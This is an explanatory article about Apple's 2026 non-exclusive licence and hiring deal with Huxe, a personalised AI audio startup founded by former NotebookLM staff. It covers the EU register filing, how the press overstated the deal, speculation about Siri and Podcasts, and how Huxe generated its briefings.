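# Speculation about Apple's use of Huxe technology for Siri and podcasts

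## Huxe, its founders and the Apple products in question

Huxe was an American startup whose app, also called Huxe, generated personalised spoken audio from each listener's data, interests or requests. A user could begin the morning with a short briefing on the day's appointments, email and news, and could ask for a podcast-style explanation of almost any subject. Three former members of the team behind NotebookLM, Google's AI research tool, founded the company in late 2024. They closed the app in May 2026.

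In October 2026 reporters noticed Huxe in a public register that the European Commission keeps under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that requires designated large platforms such as Apple to report certain deals. Apple had obtained the right to offer jobs to some of Huxe's staff and a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property. Apple has not said what it wants either of them for, and commentators have been guessing. *Apple’s Huxe deal could pave the way for AI-generated podcasts* (Chawake, 2026) gives one possible use in its title. Bergmann (2026), in *Apple holt sich Team und Technik des KI-Startups Huxe*, called Apple's plans open but thought that audio would suit voice-controlled assistants such as Siri. Others have suggested Apple Intelligence.

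How well the known facts support each of these guesses depends partly on the Apple product involved, because software that fits one product may be of little use to another.

### Siri AI, Apple Intelligence and Apple Podcasts

Siri is the voice assistant that Apple has shipped on the iPhone since 2011. Users speak or type a request, and Siri answers it or carries it out, for example by setting a timer or sending a message. Apple announced a rebuilt version, Siri AI, in June 2026. Most exchanges with an assistant are short and begin with the user's request, whereas a Huxe briefing was longer and needed only a press of the play button. Using Huxe's technology in Siri would therefore mean either longer spoken answers or programmes offered without a specific question, and commentators rarely say which they expect.

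Apple Intelligence is the name Apple introduced in 2024 for the AI features built into its operating systems. The features work inside software people already use rather than in a separate app, and they do things like rewrite a paragraph or shorten notifications. The processing happens partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers. Bergmann writes that doubters of Apple's AI strategy point to the delays in Apple Intelligence and to Apple's dependence on Google. Huxe and Apple Intelligence overlap in going through a person's email and calendar to pick out what matters, which Huxe does before presenting the result by voice.

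Apple Podcasts is an app and directory for finding, following and playing shows, nearly all of which other people make. A publisher ordinarily stores its audio with a hosting company, and Apple's app reads a feed, a file that lists the episodes and where to fetch them. Some companies also let customers connect an account. Podnews reports that members of Audible, Amazon's audiobook and podcast service, can now hear their Audible shows in Apple Podcasts this way, through an integration that The New York Times and Apple Music also use. Apple could add generated podcasts, which are podcast-style episodes with AI-produced scripts and voices. If Apple made one for a single listener, it would be a new kind of item in the catalogue, with no outside publisher or public feed.

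### NotebookLM and the people who left it

NotebookLM began as Project Tailwind, which Google introduced at its I/O developer conference in 2023. It summarises documents the user has chosen, answers questions about them and cites the passages it relies on so that the user can check its answers. Google renamed the product Gemini Notebook in July 2026.

NotebookLM's Audio Overview feature turns a user's documents into a conversation between two AI hosts. Google's *New in NotebookLM* says these generated discussions reflect the uploaded sources and the user's instructions but are not a comprehensive or objective view of a topic.

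Raiza Martin led the NotebookLM team. Lenny's Newsletter's *Behind the product* gives her title as senior product manager for AI at Google Labs, which tries out new Google products. EMARKETER's *AI brain drain* describes Jason Spielman as a designer and Stephen Hughes as an engineer, and calls all three pivotal to the team. News reports since October have tended to call them "NotebookLM developers", loosely, since only Hughes had an engineer's job. Their roles bear on the speculation about Apple because a company that hires a product lead and a designer is gaining judgment about what to build at least as much as code.

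More is on record about Martin than about the other two. AI Engineer's *Raiza Martin*, a speaker profile from a conference organiser, traces her interest in the problem to her own studies. She had left college and worked at startups and then at Google before returning to finish a bachelor's degree at Harvard while working full-time. She wanted software that could take in her course documents, connect the ideas in them and answer questions.

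Heath's *Building the Star Trek computer with Huxe's Raiza Martin* rightly introduces Martin as one of the inventors of NotebookLM, which she announced with Steven Johnson. According to Google's own history of the tool, *The inside story of building NotebookLM*, the team set up a Discord chat server to talk directly with early users, and those conversations led to the first features it added afterwards: saved notes, suggested questions and citations within the text. Josh Woodward, a Google vice-president, demonstrated Audio Overviews on stage at I/O in 2024. When Huxe's three founders left Google, NotebookLM's code and name stayed there, and Google went on developing it. Any technology Apple has licensed from Huxe therefore does not include NotebookLM.

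### From an invitation list to a closing notice

Martin, Spielman and Hughes left Google in December 2024 to start a company that EMARKETER described at the time as a stealth startup. According to AI Engineer, an early prototype combined chat, podcasts, news, images and video, and the founders narrowed it to audio after finding that users consistently preferred to listen. Martin has since argued for this kind of focus, criticising what she calls "AI demo disease", products that demonstrate a model's abilities without doing one recognisable job for the user.

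In TWiT's *Can AI curate your perfect daily briefing*, she explained that NotebookLM, her earlier work, suited exploring a fixed set of documents in depth, while Huxe was for continuous, hands-free listening to constantly updated material, including events at a child's school.

The app opened by invitation in June 2025. AppGoblin's *Huxe*, a page from a service that tracks app stores, dates the first iPhone and Android releases to the same month. In September 2025 Huxe opened the app to everyone, having raised about $4.6 million. Some accounts date the launch to June and others to September, and both are right, depending on whether the invitation period counts. Liberatore, in *Huxe, how the app that generates an audio summary of the day*, wrote that Huxe had started by invitation "last June" and was now available to all iPhone and Android users.

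Liberatore found the sound quality already good and the voices natural. He thought Huxe could become indispensable to people who are always on the move, and he gave no hint of trouble in his article.

At the end of 2025, about six months after Huxe's release, AppGoblin counted more than 29,000 Android installs, with 298 in the most recent week, and rated the app's growth as below average. Users seem to have liked the app, since 511 Android ratings averaged 4.49 out of 5 and 111 iPhone ratings averaged 4.42. But ratings come from people who kept an app long enough to care, so installs are a better guide to its reach. These are one tracker's figures from a single point in time, and usage may have changed by the spring. The app was free to download and use under its September 2025 terms, according to AI Engineer's *Huxe*.

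In a notice signed by the team, Huxe (2026) announced on 21 May 2026 that it was shutting down the app. The app was removed from Apple's and Google's stores that day, but installed copies worked until 10 a.m. Pacific time on 28 May. The company was to delete all user data permanently on 29 May. The app had operated for about eleven months from the first invitations, and had been open to the general public for about eight of them.

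If Huxe deleted its users' data as promised, their listening histories and connected accounts were gone by the end of May, and Apple could not have received them from Huxe's systems in June. It is less clear how much data Huxe had held. Martin said on the TWiT programme that the app did not permanently keep personal data. In the App Store's *Huxe* listing, the company declared that it might collect contact details, user content and usage data and link them to a person's identity. The two statements can both be true, since an app may collect data and keep it only temporarily, but the promise to delete "all user data" implies that Huxe still held some.

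### The reason Huxe did not give

The notice contains almost no explanation. The team wrote that it had "made the decision to wind down Huxe", was "moving on to new things" and would not continue developing the product. The rest is dates and thanks. The team did not mention money, user numbers, competitors or Apple.

Failory's *Turned Into A Feature*, an issue of a newsletter about startups, pointed out that Huxe announced its closure in the same month that Spotify and Amazon made their own moves in personalised podcasts. The title suggests an outsider's explanation for the closure, that a large platform can add as one feature what a small company has to sell as a whole product. Startups often fail this way, and a free app with slow growth was badly placed to survive such competition.

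The explanation that competition prompted the founders' decision rests on timing. They may have decided weeks before they told anyone, in which case the May news from Spotify or Amazon could at most have confirmed their choice. Slow growth, a free product and starting funds of $4.6 million would be enough to explain the decision without any rival, as would an approach from Apple if it came early enough. Huxe has not endorsed any of these explanations, and the public record does not show which is correct.

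If Huxe closed because too few people wanted the app, Apple acquired technology that had failed to find an audience, perhaps cheaply. If it closed because Apple wanted the team, the app's modest numbers are much weaker evidence of what Apple valued in it.

### Where the team went

The timing gives some support to the second reading. According to Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple lizenziert Technologie von KI-Audio-Startup «Huxe»*, Apple informed the Commission of the deal on 9 June 2026. This was twelve days after the service stopped. The phrase "Moving on to new things" would be equally natural for a team on its way to Apple or one that was splitting up.

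Apple disclosed only that it may make offers to certain Huxe employees. Rechsteiner, writing on 9 October, pointed out that the filing doesn't identify those employees or indicate whether any have moved. It is also unclear whether the founders are among them. Several headlines nevertheless treat the hiring as settled. Mendes (2026), in *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers*, uses the trade's word for a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff, and Bergmann's title describes Apple as getting the team as well as the technology.

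Neither the three founders nor anyone else who worked at Huxe appears to have announced a new employer since June. AI Engineer still lists Martin under Huxe, but the affiliation dates from a 2025 conference appearance, and the site warns that its labels do not necessarily show current jobs. Bergmann's report of 4 November 2026, the latest on the deal, had no information on who was changing employers. Martin, Spielman and Hughes could all be working at Apple by now without having said so, or they could have declined to join.

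## What Apple obtained: a right to hire and a non-exclusive licence

Nearly everything public about the deal comes from one short entry in the European Commission's register of acquisitions. Rechsteiner's account of the entry mentions the job offers and the licence but no transfer of shares, patents or other property, and he concludes that the deal is not really a takeover.

Apple's entries in the register tend to follow a pattern. In *Apple strikes talent and IP deal with virtual avatar startup Animato*, Mendes reproduces the entry for Animato, which made avatar software for video chats and tutoring. Under the deal, Apple "will have the right to make employment offers to and hire certain employees", receives a non-exclusive licence and acquires Animato's patent applications. The entry then describes Animato's products in one sentence and Apple's in another, from smartphones to "a variety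 of related services". It does not include Apple's reason for wanting avatar software, and the register is a poor source for Apple's product plans, whether they involve Huxe or any other company.

Apple informed the Commission on 9 June 2026, and the first reports appeared on 9 October. Scott (2026), in *Apple (NASDAQ*, credits the news site MacRumors with finding the entry.

Bergmann gives 9 June as the day Apple concluded the agreement, while Rechsteiner and Scott, more convincingly, give it as the day Apple told the Commission. Under the Digital Markets Act, a company reports a deal after the parties have agreed on it and before they carry it out, so Apple and Huxe must have settled their terms by 9 June, and perhaps some weeks earlier. Scott infers that talks were well advanced before Huxe closed. That is plausible, since Apple reported the deal only nineteen days after the closing notice,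 but a licence from a very small company need not take long to negotiate.

### What Article 14 makes Apple report

Article 14 of the Act imposes the reporting duty on "gatekeepers", the companies whose platforms the European Commission has designated as important routes between businesses and their customers. In its report on the Act for 2024, the Commission lists Apple among the six companies it designated in September 2023, with Alphabet, Amazon, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Boyce (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, describes the requirement as a duty to report merger activity.

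In EU merger law, a "concentration" is a lasting change in who controls a business or part of one. A gatekeeper must report an intended concentration if the target offers digital services or enables the collection of data. This applies however small the target is and whether or not any authority has to approve the deal, so the register contains many little-known companies.

Article 14 requires Apple to give the Commission the companies' turnover and fields of activity, the value of the transaction or an estimate of it, and a summary of the deal, including its nature and rationale. The Commission passes this information to national competition authorities but only has to publish an annual list of acquisitions, and it must respect the companies' business secrets when it does. The article does not require Apple to have or publish a product plan.

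In practice the Commission publishes entries through the year, after a delay. MacRumors' *Apple Acquisition*, a running archive of the site's reports, describes a four-month waiting period for Play, an app design tool. Apple reported that deal in February 2026, and the entry appeared in late June. Apple reported a deal with SigScalr, a maker of monitoring software, in March, and that entry appeared in mid-July. Huxe's entry followed the same timetable, so it appeared in October because of the Commission's publication delay, which is no sign that Apple was about to release anything.

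An entry describes a deal that the parties have yet to carry out, which is why Animato's entry uses the future tense. Because of the delay, Apple had already had four months to make offers to Huxe's staff by the time the public read that it could.

### Shares, assets, people and permissions

A company that buys all of another's shares gets the whole business, including its code, contracts, trademarks, debts and any lawsuits. Apple did this with PlasmaSolve, a materials science company. According to the register, Apple "will acquire the entire issued share capital". MacRumors wrongly introduced the deal as a purchase of "certain assets", which shows how loosely news reports can use these terms.

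In an asset purchase, the buyer chooses which assets to take and usually leaves the liabilities with the seller. Comte (2025), also at MLex, quotes Apple's 2025 entry for the AI company Pointable, according to which Apple acquired certain assets and hired certain employees based in North America.

Hiring a company's employees doesn't transfer the company's property. The employees bring their skill and general knowledge, but they can't lawfully bring their old employer's code or trade secrets. They can also refuse the job or leave after a year. Boyce reported a deal of this type in 2025, when Apple arranged to hire employees of WhyLabs, which made tools for monitoring AI systems.

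A licence doesn't transfer property either. The owner keeps its rights and permits someone else to do things that would otherwise infringe them, such as copying or adapting code. Apple's licence from Huxe is non-exclusive, so the licence doesn't stop Huxe from giving others the same permission.

The Huxe deal gave Apple a right to hire and a non-exclusive licence, but as far as anyone has reported, Apple owns nothing as a result. It got less than it did from Animato, whose patent applications it now has the right to own, though Huxe may have had none to sell.

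Deals that combine hiring with licensing are now common enough to have a name. Analysis Group, an economics consultancy, describes "reverse acquihires" as partnerships in which a large technology firm hires most or all of a startup's employees and licenses its intellectual property. Its examples run from Microsoft and Inflection in March 2024 to Apple and Prompt AI in October 2025. ip fray's *Apple’s acqui-hire deal with AI avatar startup Animato includes patent applications* places Animato in a growing list of Apple disclosures that mix hiring rights, licences and patents, where full purchases were once usual. The Huxe deal fits the licensing part of Analysis Group's description. Whether it fits the hiring part depends on how many employees accepted jobs at Apple, and the word "certain" in the entry leaves unclear even how many Apple wanted to hire.

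### What each right is worth

Employers can ordinarily make job offers to whomever they like, but an agreement adds the startup's consent. This protects Apple against a claim that it poached a team or induced people to break their contracts, and it probably gets the founders' help in persuading the others. The employees remain free to decline. Someone who has just closed a startup may want a rest or another startup, and engineers with experience of generated audio have many other potential employers. The entry does not show how many people, if any, accepted Apple's offer.

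The licence has a different weakness, because it leaves Huxe's owner free to license the same technology to Spotify, Amazon or Google. If Apple were planning a prominent feature around a method that only Huxe had, it would probably have asked for exclusivity or bought the method outright. But exclusivity costs money, and Apple may reasonably have thought it unnecessary. The app is gone, and a rival that licensed the technology after the team left would get code with nobody to explain it.

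But that answer applies to Apple too. Software from a young startup tends to be thinly documented, and much of how it works, including which approaches failed, is known only to a few people. If none of them joined Apple, its engineers would have permission to use unfamiliar code from a discontinued service, and might well find it quicker to write their own. It is also unclear whether Apple has the code, because a licence only permits its use and the published terms do not address the transfer of source files.

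A company can also have reasons to license a product it does not intend to use. Suppose three people who built Huxe join Apple and begin work on spoken summaries. Some of what they write will resemble what they wrote before, and without a licence Huxe's owner could accuse Apple of copying it. The licence removes that risk. It can also be a way to pay the startup's investors, who receive nothing when employees change jobs. Both purposes are common in deals of this kind.

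Much of the speculation about Siri and podcasts assumes that Apple will put Huxe's technology into a product because it now has it. The licence permits this, but it is weak evidence that Apple intends to do so, because Apple would probably have wanted the same licence even if it only wanted to hire Huxe's staff.

### Did Apple buy Huxe?

Reports disagree on whether Apple bought Huxe's technology. AppleInsider's *Apple buys an AI app that automatically generates whole podcasts* (2026) reports that the technology has been "bought by Apple", which "may also be hiring" the staff. Levytam's *Apple Strikes AI Audio Deal With Huxe, Founded by Former NotebookLM Developers* (2026) describes job offers and a licence "rather than an outright acquisition".

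AppleInsider's version is easier to defend than it first looks, because job offers and a licence can together come close to an acquisition in practice. By June, Huxe had no product on sale and no users. If most of its staff moved to Apple with permission to reuse everything they had made, buying the shares would probably have added little except paperwork and Huxe's existing obligations.

The deal's presence in the register also supports this view. Article 14 covers concentrations, and under the Commission's guidance on merger law a licence on its own can count as one only if it is exclusive, so a non-exclusive licence alone would not have needed reporting. By reporting the deal, Apple accepted that the staff and the licence together might amount to taking over a business, or at least chose not to argue the point. Apple may have reported it only out of caution, since reporting a small deal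 takes little effort and failing to report one could lead to a fine.

The wording, however, counts against all this. When Apple purchases something, it says so in the same register, as it did for PlasmaSolve's shares, Pointable's assets and Animato's patent applications. Accounts of the Huxe entry describe only offers and a licence. The distinction has practical consequences. Huxe's owner kept the intellectual property and can license it again, Apple did not take on whatever Huxe owed to its users or creditors, and each employee could turn down Apple's offer.

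It is therefore wrong to say that Apple bought Huxe or its technology. The effect may still be much the same as a purchase if most of the team joined Apple. Mendes, who counts Huxe as at least the fourth AI-related deal Apple disclosed in 2026, calls it an acqui-hire. That description is closer to the terms, but it still assumes that somebody accepted a job at Apple.

### Did the structure avoid a merger review?

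Scott writes that large companies use such arrangements to acquire talent and technology while avoiding the full review that a purchase might bring in the United States and Europe. Mendes makes the point more mildly, linking the spread of these deals to regulators' closer scrutiny of outright acquisitions.

Apple told the Commission about the deal under Article 14, four months before the press learned of it. Reporting a deal this way does not start a review or give the Commission power to block it. National authorities can use the information to ask for a review under the ordinary merger rules, but nobody has reported such a request for Huxe. Scott is right that the deal seems to have gone through without a review.

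The word "avoid" is misleading, because an outright purchase of Huxe would almost certainly not have needed the Commission's approval either. EU merger rules depend mainly on turnover. Even the lower of their two tests requires at least two of the companies involved to have more than €100 million each in sales within the EU, and Huxe gave its app away. In the United States, companies have to notify the authorities in advance only of deals worth well over $100 million, and nothing known about Huxe suggests a price near that. Some European countries can choose to review smaller deals, but they would have had little reason to review this one.

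Scott's argument suits larger deals better, and even for those, the structure offers less protection from merger review than it once seemed to. Britain's competition authority investigated Microsoft's 2024 hiring of most of Inflection's staff, decided that it could treat the arrangement as a merger, and then cleared it. Analysis Group notes that authorities and scholars have begun to re-examine startup deals made mainly to acquire staff. Simpler motives are enough to explain the Huxe deal, since Apple may have wanted a few employees and had no use for the rest of the company.

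### What Apple has not disclosed

The price is unknown, as Bergmann points out, and so is whether Apple paid one sum or separate amounts for the licence and the hires. Nobody outside the deal knows which employees could receive offers, whether Apple made any, or who accepted. Apple has not stated a purpose. The terms of the licence are also unknown, including how long it lasts, whether it covers every kind of product and whether Huxe handed over its source code.

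The Commission presumably has a figure or an estimate for the price and some account of why Apple wanted the deal, because Article 14 requires a value and a rationale. It may not know who accepted job offers, because Apple had to report the deal before carrying it out. The rationale might not mention Siri either. Article 14 sets no minimum length, and a sentence about recruiting people with experience in audio software could well be enough.

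## What commentators said Apple might do

Between 9 October and 4 November 2026, writers in several countries reported the Huxe deal, and most went beyond its terms to suggest what Apple might do with it. Some of their statements about Apple are much better supported than others, even where the wording is similar.

### Fact, inference and possibility

A disclosed fact is one that a party to the deal or a public authority has put on record. For example, Apple's receipt of a non-exclusive licence to Huxe's intellectual property is a disclosed fact because Apple reported it and the European Commission published it.

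Scott inferred from the dates that Apple and Huxe were already talking when the app closed. This goes beyond the record and could be wrong, but the dates make it more likely, and a gap of six months would have counted against it.

Apple using Huxe's technology to read Apple News aloud is a mere possibility, meaning that no known fact rules it out or makes it especially likely. Nobody seems to have suggested it, but it is as easy to defend as some of the guesses that were published. A useful way to check such a guess is to swap in another product. If a guess about Apple Podcasts would be just as plausible for Apple News, Apple Books or the HomePod, the writer has given no reason for choosing Podcasts.

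The line between a weak inference and a possibility is blurred, and English makes it worse, since writers use "could" for both.

### The suggested uses

Scott, writing in the Foreign Policy Journal, makes the most specific of the cautious guesses. He writes that Apple "could be positioning" the staff and technology to build AI features like Spotify's into its own Podcasts app, but adds that Apple has not confirmed this. He also points out that Huxe closed one day after Spotify unveiled its AI podcast generation. Spotify's launch does give Apple a motive, since companies often copy a rival's features, but the timing of Huxe's closure has no bearing on Apple and at most helps explain why Huxe gave up.

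Chawake, at Cult of Mac, suggests AI-generated podcasts because Huxe had developed a podcast generator, but he doesn't name an Apple product that would make them. They could come from Siri on request, from the Podcasts app or from a new app. His summary ends "So... yay, more AI?", so he doesn't sound enthusiastic about the idea.

In his remark about Siri, Bergmann of the German site Apfelpage says that audio and an assistant probably fit together. He uses the verb "dürfte", which expresses probability, roughly like "should" in "that should fit". He does not predict that Apple will combine them, though a hurried reader could easily think he does.

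The boldest prediction comes from the Turkish site AppleBülteni. *Apple, Yapay zeka girişimi Huxe’u bünyesine kattı* (2026) says the technology could be used in future Siri updates, the infrastructure of Apple Podcasts, and text-to-speech (software that turns written text into a synthetic voice) across the operating system. The article, credited to an unnamed editor, calls these uses "expected" without identifying anyone who expects them. It then states as fact that Apple aims to integrate speech synthesis and personalised audio into its products.

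Two other articles are more general. *Apple új AI podcast partnerrel, a Huxe-szal szövetkezik* (iTouch.hu, 2026), which the Hungarian site filed under rumours, treats the deal as another sign that Apple is serious about putting AI into its products. It argues that Huxe's technology must interest Apple because the market for AI audio is growing. *Apple licencoval AI podcasty Huxe od tvůrců NotebookLM* (Vránová, 2026) concludes that functions like Huxe's would for now run into a language barrier in the Czech Republic, but it does not claim that Apple will ever offer them.

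Rechsteiner, at the Swiss site macprime, reported the deal on the first day and offered no guess at all.

| Outlet | Date (2026) | Suggested use | Stated ground | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| macprime (Rechsteiner) | 9 October | None | None | No guess |
| iTouch.hu | 9 October | AI in Apple's products generally | Growing market for AI audio | Sure of Apple's interest, vague about the use |
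| AppleBülteni | 10 October | Siri, Apple Podcasts, text-to-speech | Huxe's skills and staff | "Expected", with Apple's aim given as fact |
| Foreign Policy Journal (Scott) | 11 October | Apple's Podcasts app | Spotify's new features | "Could be", with a note that Apple has not confirmed it |
| Cult of Mac (Chawake) | 12 October | AI-generated podcasts, no product named | Huxe's podcast generator | "Could" |
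| AppleMagazín.eu (Vránová) | 13 October | Functions like Huxe's, no product named | The licence and the right to hire | Conditional |
| Apfelpage (Bergmann) | 4 November | Siri | Audio suits a voice assistant | Fit probable, plans open |

AppleBülteni published the most confident article one day after the first reports. Bergmann published one of the most careful almost four weeks later. No new information about Apple's intentions seems to have come out in between, so the difference in confidence comes from the writers.

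### One entry behind the articles

Scott credits one news outlet, MacRumors. Vránová credits three, including 9to5Mac, where she found the wording of the register entry in Mendes's article, and MacRumors, from which she takes a point about the unnamed staff. Rechsteiner and Bergmann both link to the register. Bergmann may also have read Mendes, because both give the same count of Apple's AI-related deals this year, though they could easily have reached the same number by working from the same list. AppleBülteni gives no source.

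These five writers worked from the register entry, Huxe's closing notice and what they already knew about the companies. None of them cites an Apple employee, an internal document, code from a test version of Apple's software, or a job advertisement.

Vránová repeats a headcount from AppleInsider's *Huxe's AI tools for creating podcasts from a prompt* (2026), also titled *Apple buys an AI app that automatically generates whole podcasts*. According to its LinkedIn profile, Huxe had only five employees, and none of them listed a move to another company. The "certain employees" to whom Apple may offer jobs are therefore probably a handful of people, but the headcount doesn't clarify Apple's product plans.

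Reporters who follow Apple often have more evidence than this. Christoffel (2026), in *Here’s what Siri AI looks like on HomePod, per leak*, had evidence from a leaker known as pdfu of how the new Siri could look on Apple's speaker. Three weeks later, Apple introduced a new HomePod mini but did not update the larger model. MacRumors' *Will the Full-Sized HomePod Get Siri AI?* (2026) then pointed out that Apple's order page now mentioned a "multi-colored Siri AI glow on top" in the larger HomePod's alt text, the image description that a screen reader reads aloud to blind users.

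Both reports rest on evidence specific to the product, though leakers can be wrong and MacRumors acknowledged that Apple might have made an error. Apple would be unlikely to describe a Siri AI light on a speaker if it had no thought of putting Siri AI there. But Apple would have had to report the Huxe deal in much the same words whether it was planning a podcast generator, a better reading voice or nothing in particular.

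### Why ten articles can count as one

A search for Apple and Huxe returns a page of results linking the deal to podcasts or Siri. How much the number of results supports the idea depends on whether the writers gathered their information independently.

Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a one-in-five chance that Apple is planning a podcast generator, which is odds of 1 to 4. Ten people inside Apple who have never discussed the matter then report that it is, and each is twice as likely to report this if it is true as if it is false. Each report doubles the odds, so ten reports raise them to 1,024 to 4, a probability of more than 99 per cent. If nine of the ten had only heard it from the tenth, the same ten reports would double the odds only once, to 2 to 4, a probability of one in three.

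The articles about Huxe are like the second case but weaker in one respect, because even the original source made no claim about podcasts. The deal may reasonably slightly raise a reader's estimate of the chance that Apple plans audio features, since a company with such plans is more likely to want people who have built them. But the deal counts as evidence only once, however many outlets report it.

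If Rechsteiner and Bergmann each read the original entry before repeating the report, MacRumors is less likely to have misread it. That makes the terms of the deal more certain, but not the guesses about its purpose. A writer with long experience of Apple may also guess better than a newcomer, but the evidence is then that experience, which others can't weigh unless the writer explains it.

Apple's silence about the Huxe speculation is not evidence for or against it, because Apple has said as little about deals that led to products as about deals that didn't. When Apple bought the AI startup Xnor.ai for about $200 million in 2020, a spokesperson told Fortune that "we generally do not discuss our purpose or plans". Reisinger (2020), in *Apple buys artificial intelligence startup Xnor.ai*, warned that the purchase did not necessarily mean a smarter Siri.

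### From "licence" to "bought"

Levytam kept to the terms of the deal, but other writers made both the licence and the job offers sound larger.

On the first day, AppleInsider described the licence as a purchase, using the word "bought". According to Vránová, AppleInsider defended this by suggesting that the licence wording might be legal semantics and that the deal might in effect be an acquisition. That is an inference, but readers who see only the headline could take it for a disclosed fact. iTouch.hu called the licence a "strategic partnership", which is an odd description because Huxe had already closed its only product.

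Some headlines also made the job offers sound like a takeover. The headline of Webrazzi's *Apple, yapay zeka girişimi Huxe'un ekibini ve teknolojisini bünyesine katıyor* (2026) describes Apple taking in Huxe's team and technology, while the summary beneath it describes a hiring and licensing agreement. In Küstür's *Apple, Huxe'un yapay zekâ teknolojisini lisanslıyor* (2026), the browser-tab title describes Apple licensing the technology, while the headline above the article describes Apple absorbing it. Part of the confusion comes from the Turkish phrase in both headlines, *bünyesine katmak*, which means roughly "to bring into one's own organisation" and which business writers use for both new recruits and takeovers.

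AppleBülteni went furthest. Its article calls the deal a purchase in one paragraph and says in the next that Apple chose not to buy the company. The deal gave Apple a right to make job offers, but the article says the Huxe team will continue its work inside Apple and concentrate entirely on internal AI projects. It also says Huxe's service is closing because of the deal, although the service had already stopped in May. The writer probably hadn't looked at Huxe's own notice, so the article's confident sentence about Siri and Podcasts deserves little weight.

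The wording did not become steadily more certain with each new report. Scott and Chawake wrote "could" after AppleBülteni had written "expected", and Bergmann was careful in November. Claims seem to become more certain whenever someone shortens the terms into a headline or rewrites them without the qualifications, which can happen within an hour of the first report or not at all.

### What would make the claims testable

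Scott's suggestion is hard to disprove. If Apple Podcasts has no such feature by the end of 2027, Apple "could" still be preparing one for 2028. Bergmann's remark about Siri is hard to disprove for a different reason, because audio may suit an assistant even if Apple never uses Huxe's code.

To be testable, a prediction must name a product, a feature and a date. For example, anyone with an iPhone could check on 1 January 2028 whether "By the end of 2027, Apple Podcasts will produce an episode from a listener's written request" had come true. The HomePod report names a product and a feature but no date, so Apple could confirm it by releasing the update, but a continued wait would not clearly disprove it.

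Even if a prediction of this kind came true, it would not show that Huxe had contributed, because Apple has its own speech engineers and could build a podcast generator without outside help. Showing that would require further evidence, such as a statement from Apple or an account from a former Huxe employee who had worked on the feature.

The claim about hiring is easier to check, as Apple's earlier deal with WhyLabs shows. Apple did not answer questions about the deal, but GeekWire's *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under the radar acquisition* used LinkedIn profiles to confirm that people had moved, which the register entry could not do. The profiles listed the former chief executive, Alessya Visnjic, as an engineering leader at Apple, and three colleagues as a principal engineer, a principal designer and a product leader there. The job titles did not name a product,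 and GeekWire could describe the new jobs only as AI-related.

Huxe's staff may update their profiles in the same way. If Martin or a colleague listed a job on the Siri or Podcasts team, that would be better evidence of Apple's intentions than the articles published so far.

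## How Huxe turned personal data and news into audio

Much of Huxe's app ran on AI models it rented from others. Apple's licence can cover only what Huxe had the right to license, so its scope depends on which parts of the app were Huxe's own.

### What listeners could do

When people first opened the app, it asked to connect to their calendar and email. It then showed an editable list of suggested topics, such as philosophy, cinema or technology news, as Liberatore described in Il Sole 24 Ore. The app used all of this for the daily briefing, which Huxe's App Store listing advertised as five minutes of audio to play while getting ready. Later versions let users add an X account to the briefing, choose among shared Google calendars and listen through CarPlay, Apple's system for car screens.

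The fullest account of the app from anyone who built it is an interview with Martin in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 839 transcript* (2025). Software produced the transcript and misspelled the app's name as "Hux", so the exact wording is unreliable. Martin said the briefing also summarised any newsletters in a user's inbox. She said the briefing's popularity had surprised her because wanting to listen to email seemed odd.

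Huxe called its on-request episodes DeepCasts. Users could ask about a topic, such as the history of Victorian architecture, and Huxe promised a spoken explanation within seconds.

Stations were closer to talk radio, each covering one subject continuously. Users could build them from websites, Reddit forums, X accounts, uploaded text or a web search, but most people typed what they wanted to hear. Martin had made one that tracked what AI companies charge for their models, and she sometimes interrupted it to ask only whether Anthropic's had become cheaper.

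Listeners could interrupt by pressing a microphone button and speaking. Many users didn't know what the button was for, and Huxe renamed it several times. Martin said that people mostly listened at first but talked to the app more the longer they had used it. They may have learned to like talking to it, or the people who enjoyed talking to it may have been the ones who kept the app.

Huxe said on its home page that the screen showed context just as the hosts mentioned it.

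### What Huxe disclosed about its system

Martin said much of the app relied on commercial APIs, which let Huxe's software send requests to other companies' models, usually for a fee based on use. Huxe did not train its own voices. Martin would not name the suppliers but rejected the common assumption that former Google staff would use only Google's models. She said nearly every model on the market was useful for something. Moving the app to a different model took about a day, and the team had done it many times.

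Huxe's own work was the software that ran between calls to these models. It first tried to work out who the listener was and what they liked or might come to like. It then did the research and wrote a script for that one listener. Martin thought some similar apps failed because their makers treated the job as simple research followed by production.

Huxe also had to work on the voices, since one that suited sport might work poorly for science. Users could choose from a large number of voices, always in pairs. Huxe had tried offering larger groups and found that almost nobody chose more than two voices.

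Martin also described an editorial step in which the software cross-checked facts, looked at how recent the information was and searched for conflicts between sources. Where sources disagreed, the hosts gave the different views. She did not give an error rate. At the time, the app did not link to a programme's sources, but Martin hoped to add links within a month or so.

Huxe's main expense was tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. The app was free, but Huxe had to pay for a new script for each personal briefing, whereas a conventional podcast episode costs the same to make however many people hear it.

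Huxe seems never to have published its prompts (the instructions it gave the models), its method of ranking material, or a technical description of how the hosts resumed after a question.

### From sources to a script

*PodBench* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most practical systems of this kind, a language model writes a script and text-to-speech software reads it aloud. Huxe may have done some of this differently. Some newer models produce the audio directly, but in January 2026 they still had trouble with long programmes.

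A system first collects material, usually far more than will fit, and ranks it. A simple method would give each item points for urgency, relevance to the listener's interests and not having come up the day before, then drop whatever doesn't fit in the time.

The next step is writing the script, which is hard to tie to its sources. Menon, Cherney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-guided Reflection on Learning Outcomes*, turned part of a philosophy textbook into a podcast that students could interrupt. When a model wrote the script directly from the text, it often left out important material, and the script's length hardly depended on the source's. They therefore had one model make an outline with a section for each paragraph of the book, and another write the script section by section. The outline also gave the software a record of what it had covered.

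The script must also sound like a conversation. The instructions in *MoonCast* (2025) make one speaker a host who asks questions and sometimes misunderstands, and the other a guest who explains. Both occasionally say "um", and a sentence ends in a comma when the other speaker interrupts it. *PodAgent* (2025) divides the writing among several AI agents. A host agent chooses which experts to invite, other agents answer as those experts, and a writer agent merges the answers and removes repetition.

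Some of these techniques reduce accuracy. MoonCast's instructions call for personal stories, which a synthetic host doesn't have, so the model has to borrow or invent them. Such stories may be harmless in a chat about philosophy, but a listener who wants to know when a meeting starts is better off without them.

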